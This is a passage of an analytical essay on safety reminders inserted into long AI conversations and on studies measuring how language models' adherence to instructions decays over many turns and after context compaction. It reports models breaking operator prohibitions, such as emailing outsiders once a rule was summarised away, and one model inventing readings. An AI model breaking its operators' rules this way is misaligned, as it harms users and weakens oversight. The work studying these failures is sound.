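Critics also suspect that developers give a weakness lower priority once a reminder masks its symptoms. Training effort is limited, and companies presumably devote much of it to faults that users complain about. If a reminder ends the complaints, the underlying weakness could remain for years.

This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. Direct evidence might be an internal decision to drop a training fix because a reminder had made it unnecessary, or slower progress at companies that rely more heavily on reminders. OpenAI's and Anthropic's publications mostly suggest the opposite.

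OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress two months after the company's statement about long conversations. OpenAI had built a new set of long conversations, based on realistic situations and chosen because they were likely to make the model fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability in them. In a test in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, the October version of GPT-5 was safer, and its safety held up better as the conversations grew longer. This is the most relevant of OpenAI's results because it concerns the effect of length and not just the average score.

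OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in long conversations. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The company had retrained the model and introduced "safety summaries", short notes about serious warning signs that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation to another. These notes restate facts about the user rather than instructions, but they are still inserted text, and OpenAI was working on them and on training at the same time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had been worse at remembering instructions on long runs and that training them for this kept a model aligned for longer.

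Anthropic's models also improved when tested without the system prompt, during a period when users reported that the reminder was already running on claude.ai. The company tests conversations about suicide and self-harm this way to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. In multi-turn conversations, Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios and its successor, Opus 4.5, in 86%. In a harder test, the models took over real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.1 recovered 36% of the time and Opus 4.5 recovered 91% of the time. Neither test isolates the effect of conversation length. Anthropic might have improved the models faster if it hadn't had the reminder to rely on, but the reminder clearly didn't stop it from working on them.

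Critics can find some support in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), which includes a test in which simulated users press the model over extended conversations and graders check every reply. In the self-harm conversations, the share of replies that broke policy tripled, from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that undesirable responses hadn't increased in online experiments and that it would investigate the discrepancy. If other safeguards in ChatGPT were catching the bad replies, OpenAI was tolerating a weaker model because the system around it was strong. The simulated conversations may also be a poor guide to real ones, since OpenAI designed them to be difficult. A month later OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context, so any tolerance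 doesn't seem to have lasted long.

The self-harm patch for Fable 5, still in place after three months, is a similar case. In both cases, a weakness persisted while a safeguard was in use, but this would also happen if the weakness were hard to fix.

### Safeguards that users cannot see

Users of claude.ai can learn from the published prompt that a long conversation reminder exists, but not what it contains, how long a conversation has to be before it appears, or whether it has just influenced an answer. Codependent AI describes the reminder as "appended silently" to what the user wrote.

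People therefore have to guess why a model behaves as it does. In May 2026, Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) covered complaints about unwanted bedtime advice and reported that nobody, apparently including Anthropic, fully understood the cause. Noqta (2026), a website, inferred that the cause was the wellbeing section of the system prompt together with the long conversation reminder. The same page quotes an Anthropic employee, Sam McAllister, calling the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models, which would place the fault in training. Users without the reminder's text had no good way to choose between these explanations.

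Good behaviour is just as hard to trace to its source. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and held firm when they pushed back. Its testers used the finished product, so this behaviour could have come from the model, the system prompt, a reminder or all of them together. The source hardly matters to a parent deciding whether the app is safe, because people can judge a safeguard by testing what it does, without reading it. This is the best answer to the argument from visibility, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to know how the model would behave outside that app.

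Fitzgerald's complaint complicates the argument because he objects to seeing the reminder. He thinks users lose trust when they read instructions telling the model to watch them for signs of mental illness, and he wants safety measures to operate invisibly. But he also wants Anthropic to explain what changes and why, ask for consent and let people opt out, which it could hardly do if it kept the safeguard secret. These demands are compatible only if Anthropic explains the reminder in its documentation and keeps the text out of the conversation.

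Anthropic already publishes its system prompts in dated versions with the changes marked, and it could publish the reminder in much the same way. A commenter quoted by InfoQ, who thought it deceptive to alter a system prompt after publishing benchmarks based on the old one, was asking for little more than that. Users could forge a published reminder, which might make a company hesitate, but a forged copy of this one should gain an attacker very little because Anthropic promises that genuine reminders never reduce the model's restrictions. Publishing the exact trigger would be riskier, since people could then try to avoid it. The text alone would let users check whether the reminder restates old rules or adds new ones, but they would also need adherence figures with and without it to know how much Claude depends on it.

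## How far instructions decay when nothing restates them

Critics who say that reminders hide instruction decay are assuming that current models still have it. Longer tests from 2026 show that many models follow an instruction less well at turn 50 than at turn 1, though the size of the fall depends heavily on the model and the rule. Over a shorter span, Zhu and Yuan tested seven models from 2026 and found that average success hardly changed between turn 3 and turn 12. Li and colleagues also measured drift in 2024, but in a model that is now long out of date.

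### Fifty turns with everyday rules

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. The researchers took rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Always use emoticons in replies" from real conversations between people and chatbots. Three judge models tried each rule on 100 tasks, and the researchers discarded rules that didn't suit most tasks, that models tended to satisfy without being told, or that the judges couldn't agree on, which left 1,446. A model then wrote 50 questions about an ordinary day for each of 200 imaginary people from an existing collection. In the simplest condition, a judge model checked every reply against one rule that the user stated at the start and never mentioned again, so the scores measure adherence without reminders.

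The table shows how many percentage points each model's adherence fell between turn 1 and turn 50. When there were three rules, a reply counted as adherent only if it obeyed all of them.

| Model | Fall with one rule | Fall with three rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.0 | 33.0 |
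| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 34.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 40.0 | 54.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.5 | 62.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 37.5 |

These falls are in percentage points, although Canaverde and colleagues write them with a percent sign, because each is the difference between two accuracies. The paper's headline figures, drops of more than 11 points for one rule and more than 38 for several, are easy to misread because only the second is roughly the average across all 11 models. The first is close to the result for the best-performing model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The average drop for one rule is 26 points.

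Model size did not reliably predict how far scores fell. The smallest Qwen model lost slightly less than the largest, and Gemma3-27B lost more than Gemma3-12B. Each figure comes from 200 conversations, so chance could easily explain a gap of five points between two models, but not a gap of 50. In a separate check, the judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of answers that obeyed their rule. Such errors would lower the scores at every turn, but they would exaggerate the fall only if later replies were harder to judge.

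Deleted text, rather than instruction decay, may explain some of the lapses. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest text, which could include the rule. Conversations with GPT-oss-120B averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely, so deletion may account for part of its fall in adherence. Deletion probably doesn't explain the result for Gemma3-4B, whose conversations averaged 27,000 tokens, and it can't explain the result for Gemini, whose window holds more than a million tokens. In another condition, the user kept adding and replacing rules, and every rule in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns. Adherence still fell by 27 points on average, although the growing number of rules may have contributed.

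The larger fall with three rules could occur even if each one decays no faster than a single rule does. Suppose that adherence to each rule falls from 95% to 80% and that the lapses are independent. The share of replies that obey all three then falls from 86% to 51%, a drop of 35 points. When the user introduced the three rules ten turns apart, the average fall was 65 points, but that figure compares one rule at turn 1 with three at turn 50, so it combines decay with the effect of having more rules to follow.

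Canaverde and colleagues also had the user cancel the rule every ten turns and give a new one. Each time, average adherence returned to about its turn-1 level, even at turn 41. The models could still follow a recent instruction late in a long conversation, and only older instructions had lost influence. This is encouraging for people who use reminders, since a reminder is also a recent instruction. However, adherence tended to fall faster after a replacement than it had after turn 1.

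### Prohibitions and requirements

SEQUOR's averages don't show which rules fail. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tracked individual rules and concluded that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. If that were true in general, visible signs of compliance would be a poor guide to whether an assistant still obeyed its operator's prohibitions.

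Each trial was a scripted session in which an agent helped engineers investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the agent read a policy file containing eight formatting rules. Three required it to begin every response with "STATUS:", end it with an audit tag, and include the incident number INC-08453. The other five banned bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". The user made a few specific requests and then kept telling the agent to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

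Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models, usually 30 for each combination of model, depth and version of the experiment. One version added 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, to test the effect of clutter. Results for individual rules are available for only four models. The table gives the percentage of their summaries that obeyed each rule at turns 5 and 25 in the version without the extra tool descriptions.

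| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with the audit tag | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
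| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The contrast is clearest in Mistral Large 3, whose adherence to the ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 20%, while it included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke no rule at any depth in this version, and broke a rule only twice in 185 trials with the extra tool descriptions.

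These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Excluding Gemma, adherence was still 87% or higher at turn 25 in 11 of the 15 pairings of a model with a prohibition. Three of the other four involve the ban on bullet points, and the fourth is Mistral with the ban on code blocks. Adherence to the requirements was uneven too. Qwen usually left out the audit tag, and Nemotron did badly on all three requirements at turn 5 before improving.

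Gamage argues that difficulty can't explain the contrast, because the incident number and the ban on bullet points are both labelled hard. But the labels are a judgement, and copying a number into a long technical summary seems much easier than writing that summary without bullets. The ban on the first person has the same label and hardly decayed. The results fit a simpler explanation, that a prohibition is most fragile when it opposes a strong habit, such as using bullet points in this kind of document. Gamage also didn't adjust for the length of the summaries, though longer ones gave the models more chances to slip.

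Another experiment found nearly the reverse. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes work by Mittal, who combined formatting rules with increasingly difficult tasks. Adherence to prohibitions hardly fell, while adherence to requirements about the end of the answer fell most, by up to 50%. Mittal varied the difficulty of the task, not the length of the conversation, so this doesn't refute the claim about depth. But it does suggest that where in the answer a rule applies can matter as much as whether it requires or prohibits something. Qwen's trouble with a tag at the end of its response fits that pattern.

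The experiment may also overstate decay for rules in a system prompt. Gamage describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, but the published system prompt contains only the debugging task, and the agent reads the rules from the file. Developers commonly train models to give text returned by a tool less authority than messages from the operator or user. The user did ask the agent to acknowledge the policy, which should have given the policy some weight. The experiment is still a reasonable model of an agent that reads a project's instruction file.

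For the other eight models, the only measure is the share of summaries that broke at least one rule. Without the extra descriptions, this share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 16% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 moved between 3% and 33% with no clear trend. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every summary, even at turn 5, so this measure could not detect any decay.

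Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before adherence falls below half, which would mean at least every ten turns for Mistral and every seven for Qwen. No version of the experiment restated the rules, so the abstract's claim that restating them restores adherence is an untested prediction.

### Diluted attention or imitation

The pattern in Mistral's results has two main explanations. One is diluted attention, which Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 and Gamage also favours. On this account, the policy file eventually has too little influence to suppress a habit such as bullet points.

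The other explanation is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text so far. Every response that begins with "STATUS:" is an example for the next one, so the model can keep following a requirement even if the policy file no longer influences it. This helps much less with prohibitions, because obeying one leaves nothing distinctive to copy. But if the model breaks a ban on bulleted lists at turn 10, that list is still visible at turn 16 as an example of breaking the rule.

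Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate dilution from imitation, but prefers dilution on the grounds that if imitation sustained the requirements, adherence should have been high from the start, and Nemotron's wasn't. This argument is weak because the model had few earlier replies to copy at turn 5. Nemotron's adherence to all three requirements rose as replies accumulated, which is roughly what imitation would produce if good examples gradually became more common.

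The extra tool descriptions provide a partial test of dilution. If length alone reduced adherence, 10,000 more tokens should have reduced it at every depth. At turn 5, adherence to the ban on bullet points did fall, from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. From turn 10 onwards, however, the extra tokens made no consistent difference to Mistral, which scored 37% at turn 13 and 20% at turn 25 with or without them. Gamage also gave two other models neutral tool descriptions of similar length. These accounted for 38% of the harm from the cloud descriptions in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The content of the added text evidently matters too, and a simple calculation of attention shares does not include it.

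A better experiment would keep the length of the conversation fixed and change only the model's earlier replies, as Gamage proposes for future work. For Mistral, a researcher could take conversations at turn 25, rewrite every earlier reply without bullet points, and then ask for the summary. Imitation would explain none of the fall if adherence stayed at 20%, all of it if adherence returned to the turn-5 level of 73%, and 30 of the 53 lost points if adherence rose to 50%. To test a requirement, the researcher would instead remove examples of compliance by deleting "STATUS:" from every earlier reply. If the model then stopped writing it, the model had probably been copying itself.

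If the rewritten replies replaced every bulleted list with a numbered one, they would give the model about 20 examples of the correct format, which could raise adherence above what the rule alone achieves. Another version with no lists would help separate the effect of removing bad examples from that of adding good ones.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran this kind of experiment on a different task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger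 models were no less vulnerable to their own errors, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by them.

Adding numbers differs from following instructions, but studies of other tasks also find that models can be misled by their own replies. The closest to instruction following is *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), in which a model played a controller. With short prompts, the model performed the same whether the history contained its own replies or the real controller's. With a much more detailed prompt, its performance collapsed within ten turns when it saw its own replies. At one point it answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff. Its performance recovered when it saw the real replies, but it also began to volunteer wind and altimeter readings, as the controllers had, and invented the values.

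*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that deleting a model's earlier replies improved its answers about videos by 2.4 to 12.1 points across six models, but recovered only part of the performance lost by working in a conversation. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), removing those replies often does little harm and partly restores performance in multi-turn mathematics.

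Dilution also has experimental support. Xiang, whose theorem describes how a prompt's influence fades, told a very small Qwen model to answer only in French. When Xiang directed more of the model's attention to the system prompt, the share of long answers entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. This shows that more attention can strengthen an instruction's effect, but it doesn't show that a shortage of attention caused the decay in larger models.

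Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that differ between models. A reminder near the end of the text should counter dilution, but it leaves the earlier violations where the model can copy them. If imitation is the main cause in a developer's model, catching the first violation or removing bad replies from the history might work better than a reminder.

### Rules that change during a conversation

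Most of the rules so far have stayed in force throughout the conversation, but real users change their minds. A user might ask for every result as a table and later say to skip the table just once. The next answer should have no table, and the one after that should have one again. A model can fail by breaking a rule that is in force or by following one that isn't.

Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, built a training method called StateIF around this distinction. In StateIF, an instruction can be active, replaced, revoked, expired, waiting for a condition, or in conflict with a higher authority. It can be hard to detect when a model is still following an instruction that no longer applies. If a user lifts a ban on the first person and the next answer contains no "I", the model may still be obeying the ban or may have had no reason to use the word. Yang therefore left such rules out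 when counting how often a model made this error.

Yang tested three Qwen3 models on SEQUOR before and after training. Over 30 turns, the untrained models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters lost 17.5, 15.9 and 32.5 points, while the trained versions lost 2.5, 3.0 and 3.0. The largest untrained model scored highest of the three at the start and lowest at the end, so a test of only the first few replies would have misranked them.

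These curves come from SEQUOR's condition with three fixed rules, so they show that the trained models retained instructions better, not that they handled changes better. StateIF also complicates the contrast between training and reminders, because it teaches a model to write what is in effect its own reminder. The model begins its reasoning at every turn by listing the instructions in force and those that have lapsed. Yang explains that this puts the rules close to where the model writes its answer.

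A model that can list its current rules accurately isn't guaranteed to follow them. *StateWise* (2026) describes models that forget current rules and return to withdrawn ones. Supervised training taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to track their rules almost perfectly, but it roughly doubled how often Llama-3.1-8B went back to a withdrawn rule. Zhu and Yuan also found that models broke rules they could still state correctly.

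### When the instruction is gone

Restating a rule is most clearly useful when compaction has deleted it. In June 2026, Chen tested seven models on nine company policies and safety rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in view. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received the rule did what it prohibited 47% of the time.

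Three judge models then checked 81 of the summaries for the rule. By majority vote, 18 had kept it, and none of those runs ended in a violation. Of the 63 runs in which the summary had dropped the rule, 40% ended in a violation. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

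When Chen had the harness restate the rule after every compaction, violations returned to zero. Each restatement added about 47 tokens. In a separate test of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, agents with the restated rule completed 99%, so the reminder didn't make them overcautious. The effect of compaction also depended on where the original rule was. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was in a user instruction, 45 when it was in stored memory, and 33 when a tool had returned it.

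In this case the reminder restores missing text rather than hiding a failure to follow text that is present. If an evaluator switched off these reminders and saw violations, the cause would be the summary and the harness that relied on it, not instruction decay.

### Newer models at turn 50

Zhu and Yuan extended their test to turn 50 for three of their seven models, chosen because their performance varied widely. The share of answers that both completed the task and obeyed the rule fell from 100% at turn 12 to 95% at turn 50 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 96% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, and from 54% to 32.5% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The turn-50 figures come from only 40 scenarios.

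In a second check, Zhu and Yuan left out Gemini and scored only rule adherence. They tested six models on 12 rules about numbers, formats and logic. Average adherence was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 answers at each depth, the drop from turn 12 to turn 50 amounts to three answers. Five of the seven failures at turn 50 involved counting something within the answer. The models could still state those rules perfectly, and some might have miscounted at turn 1 too.

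These figures are rough. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 95% at turn 50 in the first check and 83.3% in the second, even though the second was more lenient. The paper also reports an overall score of 98.4% for GPT-5.4-mini in the main test, but the model's scores by type of rule average 89%. The results show that Gemini-3.1-Pro had a serious problem and the other models a much smaller one, but they are not precise enough to rank those other models.

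Critics are right that instructions decay in many models, but no standard rate applies to all of them. In SEQUOR, the fall over 50 turns with one rule ranged from 4.5 to 54.5 points. Within Mistral Large 3 alone, one prohibition lost 53 points over 20 turns while another lost none. An operator therefore can't predict from published averages how a particular model will treat a particular rule. If the model is as steady as Gemma 4 31B was in Gamage's test, a reminder hides very little decay.

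None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had been worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which suggests that the problem lasted into recent frontier models, but it didn't give a rate. Fifty turns is also short for current agents. Some researchers argue that drift levels off, but these results don't establish what happens after several hundred turns.

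Small tests can also miss a decline that matters. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to delete a file without asking, and its adherence to the rule against this falls from 99.9% to 99%. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one unauthorised deletion rises from about 10% to 63%. A test with 40 scenarios would usually show no violations at 99.9% adherence, and would still show none about two-thirds of the time at 99%.

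## How much of the decay reminders repair

A reminder repairs instruction decay completely if it brings adherence back to its level early in the conversation. Suppose the coding assistant runs the tests after 95% of its edits at turn 2. At turn 20, the rate is 70% without reminders and 90% with them. The decay is 25 points and the reminder effect is 20, so the reminders repair 80% of the decay. To calculate this for a real model, a researcher needs all three adherence rates for the same rule.

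Few experiments measure decay both with and without reminders. Gamage, for example, measured decay but never restated a rule. In the experiments that did make the comparison, the results range from a gain of under two points to an almost complete recovery. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers measured and what they counted as a reminder.

### Distance from a reference model

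Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off after a while, and that reminders make it settle at a lower level. They measured drift as the distance between the tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal.

Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tested model's probabilities are from the reference model's. It is zero when they are identical and grows when the tested model gives high probability to tokens that the reference model considers unlikely. If the tested model gave "so" and "therefore" a 50% chance each, while the reference model, GPT-4.1, gave them 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 0.51.

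Dongre and colleagues describe how the divergence D changes from one turn to the next with this equation:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the model's systematic tendency to move away from the reference or back towards it, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder, which is zero when there isn't one. To estimate g, they fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change in divergence at each turn. The expected change is zero at the equilibrium D* = −a/b. If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above D* and rise when it is below.

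For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, the fitted D* fell by about 14%, from 20.4 without reminders (a = 29.2, b = −1.43) to 17.6 with reminders at turns 3 and 6 (a = 42.9, b = −2.44). Dongre and colleagues call the downward shift consistent, but for the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B, D* rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

These figures come from an artificial task of eight turns. The model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules about length, tone and layout, while the user asked for changes that conflicted with them, such as adding a personal anecdote. Eight turns give only seven changes, which are very few for fitting a line. A negative b is also weaker evidence of a pull towards equilibrium than it seems. If nothing carried over between turns and D took a random value around 15 each time, D would usually fall after a high value, and b would be near −1. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, b was −1.05 without reminders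 and −1.01 with them.

The 8B model's fit with reminders has a different problem. Each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b, which is −1.44. A divergence one unit above 17.6 would be 1.4 units below it a turn later and 2.1 above it the turn after that. Taken literally, the equation describes swings that keep growing, so divergence wouldn't settle at 17.6.

A more basic problem is that steady divergence from GPT-4.1 may not show drift at all. LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 choose different words from the first turn, and a constant distance between them may reflect only that. Drift would be an increase in that distance. Even a constant distance wouldn't show that a model kept following its instructions, because it could break a rule equally often at every turn, or GPT-4.1 could be drifting in the same way. A model can also follow every rule while using words that GPT-4.1 would rarely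 choose.

Dongre and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which the models played customers dealing with a shop or an airline. Reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by only 6 to 12%. But scores from a judge model, which rated how well each customer kept to its profile and goal from 1 to 5, improved more. The average rose from 2.84 to 3.30 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 2.86 to 3.38 for Qwen 2 7B, and from 2.69 to 3.42 for LLaMA-3.1-70B.

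This is decent evidence that reminders help, but not that they repair decay. Without reminders, the judge's scores stayed level or improved slightly as the conversation went on, so there was little decay to repair. The models had played their customers poorly from the start, and the reminders improved their performance. Reminders can therefore have a large effect when decay is close to zero, so the size of that effect doesn't measure decay.

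### A persona that fades over 28 turns

A later experiment with newer models did find a large decline. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. After every four turns, four judge models that hadn't seen the persona description rated the latest messages on an 18-item symptom questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 54.

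One group of 200 conversations received no reminders. In the others, Leins and colleagues inserted one of three kinds of text. Full re-injection repeated the persona description. The short reminder used two sentences to refer the model to the persona in its system prompt. The third kind was a correction that a separate monitor model wrote to suit the conversation. Re-injections and short reminders appeared either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. Each inserted message stayed in the conversation for only one reply.

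| Inserted text | First score | Last score | Fall | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 19.9 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 22% |
| Short reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 27% |
| Full re-injection, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 35% |
| Full re-injection, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 38% |
| Monitor's correction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 7.7 | 87% |

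The percentages in the last column are the paper's headline results. They measure how much more slowly the score fell after the second rating, when the first inserted message could take effect, and exclude what the model lost before then. Over the whole conversation, full re-injection prevented about a third of the fall, the short reminder about a fifth, and the monitor's corrections about 61%. No method eliminated the decline, and even with full re-injection, the student had lost half of its rated symptoms by the end.

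The benefit of each re-injection also faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, every second interval between ratings contained a re-injection. The score rose by 0.8 points on average in those intervals and fell by 5.2 in the others. But when Leins and colleagues used five re-injections, the score still fell by about 12.7 points, compared with 13.1 with three. If the difference between intervals had come entirely from the re-injections, adding one to every interval would have almost stopped the decline. Much of the rise after each re-injection was therefore probably a rebound from the drop just before it, though the comparison is rough because the two schedules were run separately.

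Triggered messages did no better than scheduled ones overall, even though the median conversation received more of them (four re-injections or five short reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule). One likely reason is that a trigger can respond only after the score has moved. A higher threshold might have made the triggers more selective. The result is also weak evidence about OpenDev's triggers, which respond to definite events, such as an unfinished to-do item, rather than to a gradual change in tone.

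Full re-injection did somewhat better than the short reminder, but the evidence is modest. The difference was clear only when Leins and colleagues combined the results for the two versions of the persona, one with strong symptoms and one with moderate symptoms. Short reminders had no clear effect with the moderate version. A pointer such as Pydantic's may therefore repair less decay than repeating the instruction does.

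The symptom score doesn't measure adherence exactly, because a student who has already told the friend about the lost homework has less reason to mention it again. The score might fall somewhat even if a human played the student. The comparison between groups is still fair, since all of them discussed the same topics. However, the judges were the same four models that played the student, and Leins and colleagues had no human ratings to check their scores against.

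### Why the monitor's corrections worked better

The monitor gave the model new information, so the 87% figure doesn't show that a well-worded reminder nearly stops drift. The monitor received the persona, the last four messages, and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its rating at the start. It used these to write two to four sentences about what to change.

In the coding session, a reminder would be "Remember to run the tests after each edit". A correction like the monitor's would be "You changed the parser two steps ago and haven't run the tests since". The correction includes a fact about the assistant's mistake, much as OpenDev's reminders do when they list open to-do items.

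The scoring also favoured the corrections, because the judges scored the model on the same 18 items that the monitor tried to bring back to their targets. The model may have displayed the listed symptoms more often without playing the student more convincingly. The targets came from the first rating, not from the persona description, so a model that overacted at the start would have been told to keep overacting.

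Leins and colleagues didn't test the monitor on a fixed schedule or without the ratings, so they can't tell which part of the method produced the repair. That may not matter to an operator who only needs the correction to work. But restating the instruction accounts for the 22 to 38% repair that the other groups achieved. The rest of the 87% came from monitoring the model and giving it feedback on its errors.

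### Rules that compete with a task

The most impressive recovery comes from a test without long conversations. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, sent more than 8,000 single prompts to o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The test measures whether a model can follow a rule while doing another task, so it is only indirect evidence about instruction decay.

In the version without a reminder, the prompt asked for writing that followed a formatting rule, such as an article entirely in capital letters. It then added a second task, which might be a trivia question, some maths problems or a news story to summarise. Without the second task, the models obeyed 86 to 89% of the rules. With it, adherence fell in every case, to as low as 67% when o4-mini also had to solve five maths problems. Mittal reports falls of 2 to 21%, but those in the results table range from 1.1 to 19.5 points.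 With a reminder, adherence was 90 to 100%, usually higher than without the second task.

A reminder shouldn't normally do better than removing the distraction, but this one did, and the published prompts show why. The reminder version dropped the original writing task, so the model only had to answer a trivia question in capitals, without first writing an article in capitals. Answers to the trivia prompts averaged 248 tokens instead of 558, which gave the models fewer chances to break the rule. The new version also stated the rule on its own at the top and labelled it important. The closing sentence, which told the model to remember its formatting instructions, was only one of several changes, and Mittal acknowledges that the experiment didn't test the parts of the new format separately.

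A smaller experiment did isolate the effect of that sentence. Mittal gave the models one, two, three or five rules together with zero, one or three maths problems, and ran each combination with and without the reminder. With the reminder, the share of answers that obeyed every rule rose by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Each model gave about 120 answers with the reminder and 120 without, so those gains amount to roughly seven, three and two extra answers.

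The averages are small partly because the models nearly always obeyed a single rule, which left little to repair. With several rules, the effect was erratic. o4-mini gained 24 points with three rules and three maths problems but lost 20 with two rules and three problems, and DeepSeek lost 30 with five rules and one problem. Each combination had only ten prompts, so a 30-point loss is three answers. That is too few to show that reminders do harm when there are several rules, but enough to show that the recovery to 90 to 100% doesn't extend to a generic reminder about several rules.

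A different experiment gives some idea of how many rules a model can follow at once. Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini rewrite meaningless strings of words using rules that each replaced one word with another. Under the easiest conditions, the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word needed replacing, it could follow 18 or 19. These results come from 2,958 requests to one older model. None of the requests contained a reminder, so they don't measure how much decay a reminder repairs.

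They do suggest a limit on what long reminders can achieve. The model followed the first eight rules in a list about equally well, but did much worse on the 65th and later ones, even though the end of the list was closest to the text. Restating a long list of instructions may therefore not help every item equally, although these rules were word replacements, which are very different from a rule like "ask before deleting files."

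Kutomanov also summarises an earlier experiment that comes closer to re-injection in a real conversation. In MMMT-IF, from 2024, Epstein and colleagues had three models answer questions about images for up to 20 turns, while the user added up to six lasting rules about the form of the answers. The share of rules that the models followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth, partly because there were more rules to follow. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share by 22 points on average. That is a substantial effect for plain repetition, though part of the gain may have come from collecting scattered rules in one place.

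### Reminders during agent work

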